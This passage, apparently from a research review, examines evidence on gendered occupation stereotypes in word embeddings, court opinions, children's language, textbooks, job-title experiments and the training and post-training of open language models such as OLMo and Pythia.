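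The workers' judgments matched the embedding better in obvious cases. When they suggested words they considered stereotypically male or female, such as "football" and "sewing", 89% of the most popular suggestions were closer to the expected pronoun in the embedding. These were the examples workers thought of most often, so the result is weak evidence about less clearly stereotyped jobs, such as lawyer.

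Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the Google News embedding with a GloVe embedding of web pages. The two ranked occupations by gender association in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81, so the associations are not limited to news writing or to one method of making vectors. But this agreement doesn't rule out errors that both embeddings share, such as those caused by words with double meanings.

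The study is best known for its analogies. An embedding can often complete an analogy by arithmetic. For "man is to king as woman is to …", subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". In the study, the same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

To avoid choosing examples by hand, the researchers also had a program search for pairs of words that differed in the same way as "she" and "he". It produced 150 pairs. At least half of the ten workers judged 29 of these to be gender stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and at least half judged 72 to be appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

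Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, object that the usual program for completing analogies can't return any of the words in the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to …", it can't answer "doctor", the most obvious unbiased answer. When they removed this restriction, the standard method answered "doctor", and it completed the computer programmer analogy with "computer programmer". The search for pairs has the same limitation because it never pairs a word with itself.

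This is a good reason not to treat "homemaker" as evidence of how the embedding represents women programmers. But the new answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the rule, the method also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. It often repeats a word from the question, so the answer "doctor" is very little evidence about whether the embedding is biased.

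The answer also depends on how many words the program considers. With the search method that Bolukbasi and colleagues designed, the doctor analogy gives "nurse" if the program considers the 10,000 most common words, "midwife" if it considers 50,000 and "gynecologist" if it considers 100,000. The last answer may reflect the gender of a doctor's patients more than that of the doctor. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to measure them. A word's association score is a better measure because "doctor" can score zero if it is equally close to male and female words.

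### Gender in court opinions

Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, analysed 6.7 million decisions by US state courts. The analysis used career words from Caliskan and her co-authors and gender words from another study. The career words were more closely associated with men, but by only 0.03, less than half the standard deviation for common words in the corpus (0.07). Using only some of the words reversed the direction.

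Baker Gillis blamed the borrowed word lists and made new ones from the court decisions. A program compared sentences about men with sentences about women and picked out the 250 words most typical of each. The male words included "office", "company", "defendant" and "trial", and the female words included "husband", "children" and "divorce". Baker Gillis then grouped these words by topic and measured their gender associations in an embedding of the same decisions. Employment words now had a male association of 0.19, and family words had a female association of 0.22.

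The second set of results is less impressive than it looks, because all the employment words came from the male list and all the family words from the female list, so the test was almost certain to produce these associations. The more useful finding is that none of the 250 most female words was about employment. This shows a real difference in how courts write about men and women, and it doesn't depend on the embedding.

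Part of the difference must come from the cases. A judge has to write about husbands and children in a divorce case, and about a defendant, who is usually a man, in a criminal case. Because no legal terms were typical of sentences about women, Baker Gillis suggests that the law may treat women as less meaningful subjects. We would have to compare men and women in similar cases to separate this explanation from the effect of the mix of cases.

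The association between men and employment words weakened over the past century and was close to zero after 1980. Women's share of the workforce grew over the same period and accounts for 88% of the variation in the association. But any two things that change steadily over a century will correlate, so this figure is weak evidence that one caused the other. The association may also have weakened simply because more women appeared in court cases as workers.

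Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2020), in *Stereotypes in High-Stakes Decisions*, used similar measurements to compare judges on US federal appeals courts. They measured how strongly each judge's written opinions linked men with careers and women with families, and called this the judge's gender slant. An earlier version, *Stereotypes in High Stake Decisions* (Ornaghi, Ash and Chen, 2019), describes the corpus as all the published opinions of these courts from 1890 to 2013.

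In the final version, Ash, Chen and Ornaghi report that judges with more slant were more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if a woman had made it. These judges also assigned fewer opinions to women judges and cited fewer opinions by women.

Courts assign cases to these judges almost at random, so judges with more slant are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases. The researchers also accounted for the judges' personal characteristics. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, and judges with more slant also voted more conservatively in cases about gender. Slant may therefore reflect broader views about women that affect how a judge treats colleagues.

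Neither study shows that people see legal jobs as male. The words "defendant" and "trial" can be typical of sentences about men because more defendants are men, even if writers have no expectation about the lawyers' gender. A judge who links men with careers in general may have no particular belief about lawyers. The results on reversals and citations show how colleagues treat women judges, but not whether people think of a judge as a man.

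Measuring the gender associations of the word "lawyer" in court opinions would not be enough to study stereotypes about lawyers. In the sentence "He told his lawyer that he had signed the contract", all three male pronouns refer to the client. The lawyer could be a woman, but a program that counts nearby words would still link "lawyer" with men. Researchers would have to work out which person each pronoun refers to. They would also need text from outside the courts, because judges write the opinions and know far more about who practises law than most people do.

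## Whether gendered text shapes what people believe

The gender associations in text match people's own fairly well. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared word embeddings with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine 4,671 English words seemed. The correlation was 0.63 for embeddings trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for those trained on Wikipedia.

There are three possible explanations for this agreement. Writers may already think of engineers as men and write accordingly. Readers may pick up the idea from what they read. Or a third factor, such as most engineers being men, may lead people both to write about male engineers and to expect engineers to be men, even if reading has no effect on what they believe about engineers.

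All three explanations could be true at once, so a study's value depends on which of them it can exclude. A correlation between text and belief excludes none of them. Measurements over time can show whether text or belief changed first, but a third factor could have affected one before the other. If researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, neither the readers' earlier beliefs nor their surroundings can explain an average difference between the groups afterwards.

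### Comparing languages

Lewis and Lupyan tested whether people have stronger gender associations in countries where the local language has stronger ones. They used IAT scores from 657,335 visitors to Project Implicit in 39 countries, collected from 2005 to 2016. The test measured how strongly people associate men with careers and women with families, not their associations with science or law. They matched each country with its most widely spoken language, giving 25 languages, and used WEAT scores to measure the same association in text.

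Implicit associations were stronger where the association in text was stronger. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles, which covered 20 of the languages. These figures are imprecise because there were so few languages. The 95% confidence interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The differences between countries were small. After the researchers adjusted for participants' age and sex and the order of the test, the country averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, less than a tenth of the spread among individuals.

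For explicit associations, the correlations were −0.08 with subtitles and 0.34 with Wikipedia, and neither was distinguishable from zero. But 25 languages are too few to tell 0.34 apart from the 0.48 for implicit associations, so we can't conclude that text is related only to implicit associations. Lewis and Lupyan suggest that their explicit measure, the difference between two ratings on a seven-point scale, may have been too coarse.

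A third factor could easily produce these correlations. Eleven of the 25 languages are Germanic or Romance, and the countries where people speak them share much of their history as well as related languages. The median age of a country's population correlated at 0.61 with implicit associations, which is higher than the correlation for text, even though the researchers had adjusted for each participant's age. They speculate that young people in countries with older populations hear more from old people. But these countries also tend to be richer, and they differ in many other ways.

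The researchers also tested a preregistered prediction by comparing British and American English. They had data from 27,045 people on 31 IATs, most of them unrelated to gender, such as one on lawyers and politicians. When an association was stronger in one country's text, it tended to be stronger among that country's participants too. The correlation across the 31 topics was 0.3, so text accounted for about 9% of the differences. This comparison avoids translation and the large wealth gaps between countries such as Norway and Indonesia. It still can't show that text shapes people's associations, because people who associate two ideas more strongly will probably write about them that way.

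Lewis and Lupyan's best argument that language shapes what people believe is based on job titles. People had stronger implicit gender associations where their language had more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" (a correlation of 0.57). Writers can't choose these forms freely. Someone who argues in Finnish that nursing is unsuitable for men has to use a neutral word for "nurse", while someone who encourages men to become nurses in Spanish has to use a gendered one. These forms therefore reflect the writer's beliefs less than other features of text do.

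That makes it harder to argue that the forms merely reflect current beliefs. But people may have coined and kept separate titles because their society divided work sharply between men and women, and that division could also explain today's associations. Grammatical gender, which changes even more slowly than job titles, made no detectable difference, which is also some evidence against the argument that language shapes beliefs. Speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender scored only 0.01 higher on average than speakers of the 13 without it.

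### Wealth and individualism

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (Napp, 2023) identifies two plausible third factors, national income and individualism, meaning how far a culture puts the individual before the group. Napp measured three stereotypes in Wikipedia and in web pages, in about 80 languages each, and matched each language with the country that contributed most to its Wikipedia. The main analysis covered 63 cases with data on both factors.

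The table shows how many standard deviations stronger the stereotype in text was when a country was one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| Stereotype in text | Individualism | National income |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Men with mathematics, women with liberal arts | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| All three combined | 0.67 | 0.54 |

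When Napp put both measures into one analysis, only individualism still mattered. Separate tests of each association showed that words for careers, mathematics and science were closer to male words in individualistic countries. The result therefore doesn't come only from a link between women and the arts or the family.

This pattern may seem surprising because women in rich countries generally have more legal and educational equality. Napp's preferred explanation is that when women are free to study mathematics and few do, people may conclude that women don't like it. Where custom or law restricts women, people can blame the restrictions instead. The Netherlands, which combined high gender equity with strong science stereotypes in the 66-nation study, fits this account.

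Napp did not measure what people believe, so the study can't show whether text influences beliefs. But it weakens the case that Lewis and Lupyan's correlations arise because people learn stereotypes from text. If individualism strengthens stereotypes in text and, separately, in people's minds, the two will be correlated across countries even if reading has no effect on beliefs.

The measurements may also favour rich countries. Napp used computer translations of English words from IATs, which may suit Western languages better. The amount and kind of text online also depend on a country's wealth. The result held when Napp looked only at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so weak data from poorer countries can't fully explain it. But the languages' stereotype scores from the two sources of text were only moderately correlated (0.59).

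### A century of American text

Comparing decades within one country avoids the problem of translation. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared US census figures with a separate embedding of American text for each decade of the twentieth century. In each decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with more women were closer to female words, and a given degree of closeness corresponded to about the same share of women in every decade. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, occupations became less associated with men on average.

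We would expect this if people write about the workforce they see. It doesn't show what readers learned, because nobody collected comparable ratings of occupations in every decade. Ratings of 230 adjectives do exist from 1977 and 1990, and both sets correlated with the text of their time. Ratings from only two years can't show whether text or belief changed first.

A second analysis comes closer to separating people's beliefs about occupations from the share of women who work in them. Garg and colleagues compared an embedding of Google News with crowdworkers' ratings of occupations, taken from Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, and with the share of women in each occupation in 2015. The embedding had a correlation of about 0.81 with the ratings and about 0.64 with the shares of women. When the researchers used both to predict the embedding scores, the ratings still helped, but the shares of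 women no longer reliably improved the prediction.

If an occupation was more male in the embedding than its workforce would predict, crowdworkers also tended to rate it as more male than its workforce (correlation 0.65). The current workforce therefore can't fully explain why text and belief agree. But the 2015 figures are an imperfect record of the workers whom journalists and crowdworkers had met or heard about. If both groups had an earlier workforce in mind, they would differ from the 2015 figures in the same direction even if neither had learned from the other.

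Later work weakly supports the historical trend. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, found that occupations had a male association of 0.20 in old books, most of them published before 1923, and roughly zero in later conversations and in film and television. The researchers point out that old books differ from television scripts in much more than age. Some of the apparent change could also come from the method, because embedding scores depend on how common male and female words are. If writers mentioned women more often as the century went on, scores could have shifted without any change in what they wrote about women's work.

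### What children hear and read

If language teaches stereotypes, those stereotypes should appear in what children hear and read before they know much about the workforce. Charlesworth and her colleagues collected more than 65 million words in seven corpora: children's speech, parents' speech to children, adults' telephone calls, and books and screen scripts for children and adults. They measured four associations, including men with science and women with the arts. The overall effect size was 0.57, and it was 0.61 in the speech of the children, whose average age was about three.

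The study found no reliable difference between the child and adult corpora. The estimated difference was 0.16, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.51, so a substantial difference is still possible. Results for single associations were even less certain. In children's films and television, science was closer to female words and the arts to male ones (−0.44), but this could easily be due to chance.

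The researchers also scored 82 occupations, and the scores correlated at 0.53 with the share of men in each job in 1998. In children's speech, where fewer of the occupations appeared, the correlation was 0.46. "Engineer" was the seventh most male occupation overall. "Lawyer" was near the middle, next to "fisher" and "carpenter", and "programmer" was among the ten or so most female. Most carpenters and programmers are men, so the position of "lawyer" isn't good evidence about lawyers.

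Three-year-olds have seen few engineers at work, so much of what they say about engineers must come from other people or from stories and television. Direct experience of the workforce is therefore a less likely explanation for children's stereotypes than for adults', though this doesn't explain how children learn them. The parents' speech had no link between women and home or men and work (−0.13), while the children's had a fairly large one (0.69). The margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be chance, but the figures don't support the idea that children simply copy their parents' sentences. Charlesworth and colleagues say that stereotypes in language and who does which job could each influence the other.

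Schoolbooks are a useful case because pupils don't choose them. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, analysed 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries. Male nouns and pronouns appeared 178,142 times and female ones 82,113 times. The occupations that appeared most often with male words included physicist and mathematician, and those that appeared most often with female words included nurse and domestic helper. In Australia, Britain and the United States, six of the 15 most common occupations appeared with female words about as often as with male words, or more often. In South Asia, 14 of the 15 appeared mostly with male words.

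The program counted any male or female word that appeared in the same sentence as an occupation, so a mention of a male patient could make a doctor look male. This error affects the results for individual occupations more than the overall finding of a shortage of women.

Women appeared more often in the textbooks of richer countries and of countries where they had more legal rights. This study and Napp's measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A textbook can mention women as often as men and still show most of them in domestic roles. In 23 of the countries, the government distributes approved books to schools, so pupils' beliefs can't have determined what they read. But the officials and authors who produce the books share a culture with the pupils' parents, and Crawfurd and colleagues say that biased books could cause unequal norms or result from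 them. They had no data on the pupils' beliefs.

Families choose the books children read at home, and their choices seem to reflect existing beliefs. Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues, in *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, studied 247 popular books for children up to the age of five. Adults rated how masculine or feminine the words in the books were, and a group of words for professions, including "judge", "mayor" and "clerk", was among the most masculine. Using online reviews to estimate who was reading each book, the researchers found that girls were more likely to get books with feminine content and boys books with masculine content. If parents give a boy books about trucks because they expect him to like them, a correlation between his reading and his beliefs may come from his parents rather than from the books.

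Children's own stories also suggest that they do more than reproduce what they read. *Boys write about boys* (2021), a study of more than 100,000 young writers in Britain, found that younger children wrote mostly about their own sex. As they grew older, girls wrote more evenly about both sexes, while boys still wrote mainly about boys. Male names were over-represented in published children's books, so girls who simply imitated those books should have written more about males than females. Researchers would need to follow the same children for years to separate the effects of reading, parents and growing up, and Prystawski et al. (2022) note that few such records of children's language exist.

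### An experiment with online searches

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran an experiment to test whether searching for occupations changes what people think about them. A representative sample of 423 Americans completed it. Each participant looked up 22 occupations from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. The researchers randomly assigned some to find a picture of each occupation with Google Images and others to find a written description with Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

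People who searched for images gave more gendered ratings. On average, their ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group, which is 3% of the length of the scale. The effect was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. Text searches made almost no difference compared with the control group (0.001).

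Because participants were randomly assigned to see the images, the experiment shows that gendered material can change people's answers. The evidence that text does not teach stereotypes is weak. The test for equivalence between the text and control groups could exclude only effects of 0.11 or more, so it could not exclude one as large as the effect of images. Most pictures of a worker show the person's apparent sex, while a news report can describe a chemist's work without mentioning it. The descriptions that participants found were far less gendered than the pictures, so the experiment mainly tested ordinary news text, not text full of "he" and "she".

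The researchers also compared people who had uploaded gendered pictures with people who had uploaded gendered descriptions of the same jobs. The ratings were again stronger for pictures (0.41) than for descriptions (0.35). This comparison is less reliable because participants chose what to upload, and those who already expected a plumber to be a man may have chosen a picture or description of a man.

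Participants then took the gender-science IAT. The image group's average D score was 0.11 higher than the control group's and 0.05 higher than the text group's, though the second difference could be due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group.

A difference of 0.11 is nearly twice the estimated decline in the average score between 2007 and 2018. The IAT is probably sensitive to recent experience, as it seemed to be among the Hawai'i law students who had just read different résumés. An hour or so of searching is unlikely to have changed people's lasting associations more than a decade of social change did. The effect after three days suggests that recent experience can influence scores beyond a single session. Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT results suggestive and rely more on the ratings, which were more stable across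 their two studies.

Across 685 occupations, about 57% of the faces in Google's image results were male on average, compared with 54% of the workers in US statistics. The gap is small on average, but someone who learned about jobs only from these pictures would expect too few women. The experiment didn't include legal occupations, so we don't know whether pictures of lawyers or judges would have the same effect.

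### Experiments with job titles

Other experiments change only the wording of a job title. In German, the masculine plural "Ingenieure" can mean male engineers or engineers of both sexes, while the pair form "Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure" names both women and men. If researchers assign the two versions to children at random, a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording.

Vervecken and Hannover, in *Yes I Can!* (2015), describe a 1984 study in which Hyde told children about an invented job, "wudgemaker", calling the worker "he", "she", "they" or "he or she". Children who read or heard "he" thought women would be less able to do the job than children given the other wordings did. Because the job was invented, neither a real workforce nor an earlier belief about the job could explain the difference. The study shows that a pronoun can shape children's beliefs about who suits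 a job when they know nothing else about it.

Real jobs are a harder test because children already have ideas about them. Vervecken, Hannover and Wolter (2013, *Changing (S)Expectations*) studied traditionally male occupations in three experiments with 809 primary pupils. Children associated these jobs more strongly with women when the titles were in the pair form. Vervecken, Gygax and colleagues (2015, *Warm-hearted businessmen, competitive housewives?*) report that recent studies found the same in adults, and that pair forms also made people think women were more likely to succeed in male-dominated jobs.

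One objection is that children may understand the two titles differently. A child who takes "Ingenieure" to mean male engineers will think of men when asked about them. The pair form would then clarify whom the question is about without necessarily changing what the child believes about engineers. The objection applies less to questions about the child's own future, because a girl who says she could become an engineer is talking about herself.

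Vervecken and Hannover asked such questions in two experiments with 591 Dutch- and German-speaking primary pupils. Pair forms made the children more confident that they could do traditionally male jobs. The children also thought these jobs were less difficult, which accounted for the whole effect on confidence in the researchers' analysis. If that is right, the wording helped partly through another stereotype, because children tend to think that jobs done by women are easier. But the researchers randomized only the job titles, so children who felt more confident for some other reason may also have judged the jobs to be easier.

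The newest of these experiments found a significant effect only among girls. In *Effects of Gender-Fair Language on the Cognitive Representation of Women*, Lenhart and Heckel (2025) gave 218 German pupils in the third and fourth grades one of two versions of a questionnaire. With pair forms, girls were more likely to think of women in traditionally male jobs and were more confident that they could do those jobs themselves. With fewer than 60 boys in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, so its results aren't good evidence that wording has no effect on boys.

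Earlier results for boys were mixed. According to Lenhart and Heckel, pair forms raised boys' confidence about male jobs in Vervecken and Hannover's study but not in a French study of 250 teenagers by Chatard and colleagues. Girls became more confident about these jobs in all three studies, so the result for girls is more dependable.

It is unclear how far this applies to English, in which most job titles have a single form. Neutral titles alone may not prevent the problem. Vervecken and Hannover cite a study by Liben and colleagues in which some English-speaking children aged 6 to 11 did not understand that titles such as "doctor" can apply to both men and women.

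It is also unclear how long the effects last. In Lenhart and Heckel's study, the job titles were part of the questionnaire, so children saw the wording as they answered. A girl who feels more able to be an engineer while reading "Ingenieurinnen" may no longer feel that way a week later. Repeated exposure could build a lasting belief, or children could stop noticing the wording.

Schools would be a practical place to test whether gendered text shapes beliefs. Crawfurd and colleagues mention a trial in Kenya that randomly varied access to new textbooks and found no average effect on learning. A similar trial could randomly assign schools one of two editions of the same science book, one with mostly male scientists and one with equal numbers of men and women. A year later, it could ask pupils who works as a scientist and whether they could do so themselves.

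## From training text to language model output

Researchers can change the text a language model learns from, train it again and see what is different, an experiment they could never run on a child. This requires access to the training text, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish. Much of the research therefore uses smaller open models, especially the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute releases the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during training.

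### How developers train a model

A base model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose "The engineer said that" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. The model makes the smallest errors if it gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 20%, so training moves it towards those probabilities. Few phrases recur this often, so the model also has to generalize from similar passages, such as ones about technicians.

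The output also depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, this model would write "he" 80% of the time. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the more likely word, here to about 88% at 0.7 and almost 100% at 0.2. The output can therefore amplify the skew in the text even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the full training of a recent model. They first trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from websites and other documents. In a second stage, called midtraining, they used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. A short third stage taught it to handle long documents and completed the base model.

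Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example requests and answers.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, becoming more likely to write the better one and less likely to write the worse one.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks and gets a reward when a program confirms the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

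### What would show that an association came from text

Unlike people, a base model has no direct contact with workers, so its associations with engineers must come from its training text or from the way developers trained it. It is still unclear whether the text's influence comes from pronouns near the job title or from indirect links like those in word embeddings.

A correlation between text and output can't show which feature of the text caused the output, because jobs that occur near "he" also tend to occur near other words associated with men. A better test changes one feature of the text, keeps everything else the same and trains the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, point out that a feature can be a cause without being the only one. If removing it weakens an association, it was a cause, even if some of the association remains.

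### Experiments that change the training text

In an early experiment of this kind, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* estimated how much each article from 20 years of the New York Times contributed to word embeddings' association of men with science and women with the arts. Training new embeddings without the 10,000 articles with the largest estimated contributions, less than 1% of the total, cut the WEAT effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 in one type of embedding. Removing articles at random rarely made a significant difference.

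Most of the influential articles affected the association in the direction one would expect. Those that strengthened it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. But many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and both "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarer words in the test. A few articles can change a rare word's vector a great deal, so part of the large effect reflects a weakness of WEAT.

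Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, did a similar experiment with language models. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for four models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For one model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

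They measured the effect with WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A model has a stereotypical bias if it links a pronoun to a job more readily when the pairing matches the stereotype. The change in pronouns reduced this bias in every model and reversed it in the largest one. The models' general language ability hardly changed.

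This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text affect how a model links gender and jobs. But Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns throughout the text, including in passages unrelated to work, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from pronouns near job titles and how much from the general shortage of "he".

Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned jobs for which a model showed a bias on WinoBias. In one version they changed male pronouns to female ones in documents about male-stereotyped jobs, and in another they did the reverse for female-stereotyped jobs. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, from 2018, had used a broader method, swapping every gendered word for its opposite.

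The experiment used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in a short stretch of training, depending on the model and the version, and changed less than 1% of the tokens. The bias fell in both models and for both groups of jobs. Because the edits worked in both directions, a general increase in "she" can't explain the results.

Nadkarni and colleagues also found that training a model twice on the same text gave slightly different results, probably because of how the work was divided among processors. They therefore ran each version three times and compared it with repeated runs on the original text. This precaution is useful, but the larger model's results still rest on only 29 sentence pairs for male-stereotyped jobs and 18 for female-stereotyped ones. The researchers also edited text from early in training, so later text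 might have restored the bias.

These experiments show that pronouns in training text are one cause of gender bias in base models. They don't show how large the effect is over a full training run, and they measure how a model interprets a sentence rather than which characters it invents. Researchers studying invented characters have so far only compared training text with model output, without changing the text.

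### From training text to stories about workers

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues made this comparison for 220 occupations in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024, revised 2026). They used Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens on which the Allen Institute trained the first OLMo models. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted the male and female words in the same sentences as the job title. Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the share of female words was lower than women's share of the US workforce.

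They then had three versions of OLMo write about each occupation: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version called Instruct, which had also gone through DPO. The base model received 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the lawyer". The three models wrote more than three million texts in total, with four settings for choosing words and 50 texts for each combination. The researchers kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female.

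To measure stereotyping, they used a stereotypical association score. For each job, the score is half the sum of two differences:

score = ½ × (|women's share − 0.5| + |men's share − 0.5|)

If women account for 29% of the gendered words for a job, the shares for women and men each differ from 0.5 by 0.21, so the score is 0.21. The score is 0 if men and women have equal shares and 0.5 if only one sex appears. It therefore measures distance from an equal split, not from the actual workforce or from what people believe.

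The table shows the scores for three groups of occupations. It also shows how many percentage points women's share of the output was above or below their share in the training text.

| Occupations | Measure | Training text | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | Score | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Women, against text | | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life, physical and social science | Score | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
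| | Women, against text | | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Legal | Score | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| | Women, against text | | −8.6 | +22.1 | +43.8 |

Post-training shifted the model's output for legal jobs from mostly men to mostly women, although the score barely changed, from 0.28 for the base model to 0.26 for Instruct. The score measures only the distance from parity, so 29% women and 71% women give the same result. On the second measure, Instruct's share of women is 43.8 points higher than the training text's. The training text must therefore have had about 29% women in legal jobs, because adding 43.8 points to 71% would give more than 100%. That puts women's share at about 20% for the base model and 73% for Instruct.

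Most of the nine legal words in the study, such as "attorney", "barrister" and "prosecutor", mean some kind of lawyer, and women are 42.9% of US lawyers. By that standard, the base model wrote about far too few women and Instruct about far too many. "Paralegal" was also on the list, but the published results combine all the legal jobs, so they don't show whether the models treated paralegals and judges differently.

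SFT clearly increased women's share in computing and mathematics, but it is uncertain by how much because two measures give different results. The SFT model's score of 0.01 implies almost equal numbers of men and women. The training text's score of 0.32 implies 18% women, and adding the 18.5-point increase from the comparison with the training text gives only about 37%. The results may differ because the score counts gendered words, while the comparison counts whole generated texts. A long story about one woman can contain dozens of female words but still counts as one text.

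### Whether the base model amplified the skew

On average, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in the training text. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the text's bias. Temperature is unlikely to be the main reason, because differences in prompts and settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in each model's results.

Some of the gap could come from the counting method. The count for the training text, like the one in the study of schoolbooks, included any gendered word in the same sentence as a job title, even if it referred to someone else. Words about other people make the gender balance of different jobs look more alike than it is. The model's texts start with the worker, so their pronouns are more likely to refer to that person. The model could therefore seem to exaggerate the training text's gender differences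 between jobs even if it reproduced them exactly.

The increase in women after post-training is too large for this explanation, but the prompts also changed. The base model continued an unfinished sentence, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a lawyer." Thaler and colleagues had to use different prompts because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. Wording had little effect within each set of prompts, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show how the tuned models would continue the base model's sentences.

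The tuned models also kept part of the old pattern. Women's share was higher in Instruct's output than in the training text in almost every field, but it rose least in manual jobs that people already see as men's work. It rose by 10 points in construction and 7 in installation and repair, compared with 52 in the sciences.

Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data. In the SFT examples, 39% of the gendered associations with jobs were female, a more balanced split than in Dolma. In the DPO data, the better answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than the worse ones (20.4%), and both leaned male. Learning to prefer the better answers could therefore have moved the model towards balance, but it is harder to see why this would take legal jobs past balance to 73% women.

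### Four stages of OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares the base version of a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with the versions after each stage of post-training: SFT, DPO and RLVR. Audits of finished commercial models can't make this comparison because they test only the last stage.

Each version wrote short stories about people in 15 occupations, including engineer, programmer, scientist and doctor, but none in law. In half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt didn't give the person's gender, which left the choice to the model. Another language model then classified the character as male, female or unstated. When the researchers tested this classifier on stories whose prompts did specify a gender, it classified 90.5% correctly and assigned the opposite gender to 5.5%.

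They reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a female character at each later stage with the odds in the base model. The odds are the probability that the character is a woman divided by the probability that the character is a man.

| Stage | Odds ratio for a female character | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
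| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 means that the odds of a character being a woman are multiplied by 3.14, not that there are 3.14 times as many women. If 20% of the base model's characters in a job were women, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 0.785, or 44% women. A starting share of 50% would rise to 76%.

The estimate rises at every stage, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the later increases are uncertain. The increase is clearest at the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

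The job affected the odds of a female character far more than the stage of training did. The odds were more than 1,000 times as high for secretaries as for carpenters, and about six times as high for scientists as for programmers. As with the older OLMo model, post-training raised the share of female characters without removing the differences between jobs. Gadhia and colleagues found that the model's share of women exceeded women's share of US workers in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and that the gap grew during post-training.

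Female characters were more common, but not necessarily more varied. When the prompt specified the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had less effect on those about women. After SFT, the stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men, a difference that counting male and female characters would not show.

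### Whether the tuning data explain the shift

Gadhia and colleagues also examined the roughly 2.1 million examples used for SFT. Female words, such as "she" and "mother", outnumbered male ones by 7.7%. If the model had matched this proportion, the odds of a female character would have been about 1.08, which means 52% of characters would have been women. The researchers conclude that the surplus is too small to explain the shift. Mentions of occupations don't explain it either, because most of them were associated with men.

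This is a good argument against an explanation based on simple word counts, but it doesn't rule out the tuning data as the cause. The researchers classified the gender of workers mentioned in users' requests, whereas developers usually train a model to produce the answers. Those answers could have mentioned more women than the requests did.

The total word count could also be misleading, because most of the 2.1 million examples probably don't include invented workers. A few thousand stories with female engineers could strongly affect how the model writes such stories while hardly changing the total. To check this, researchers would have to pick out the answers that invent a person with a job and count the men and women in them.

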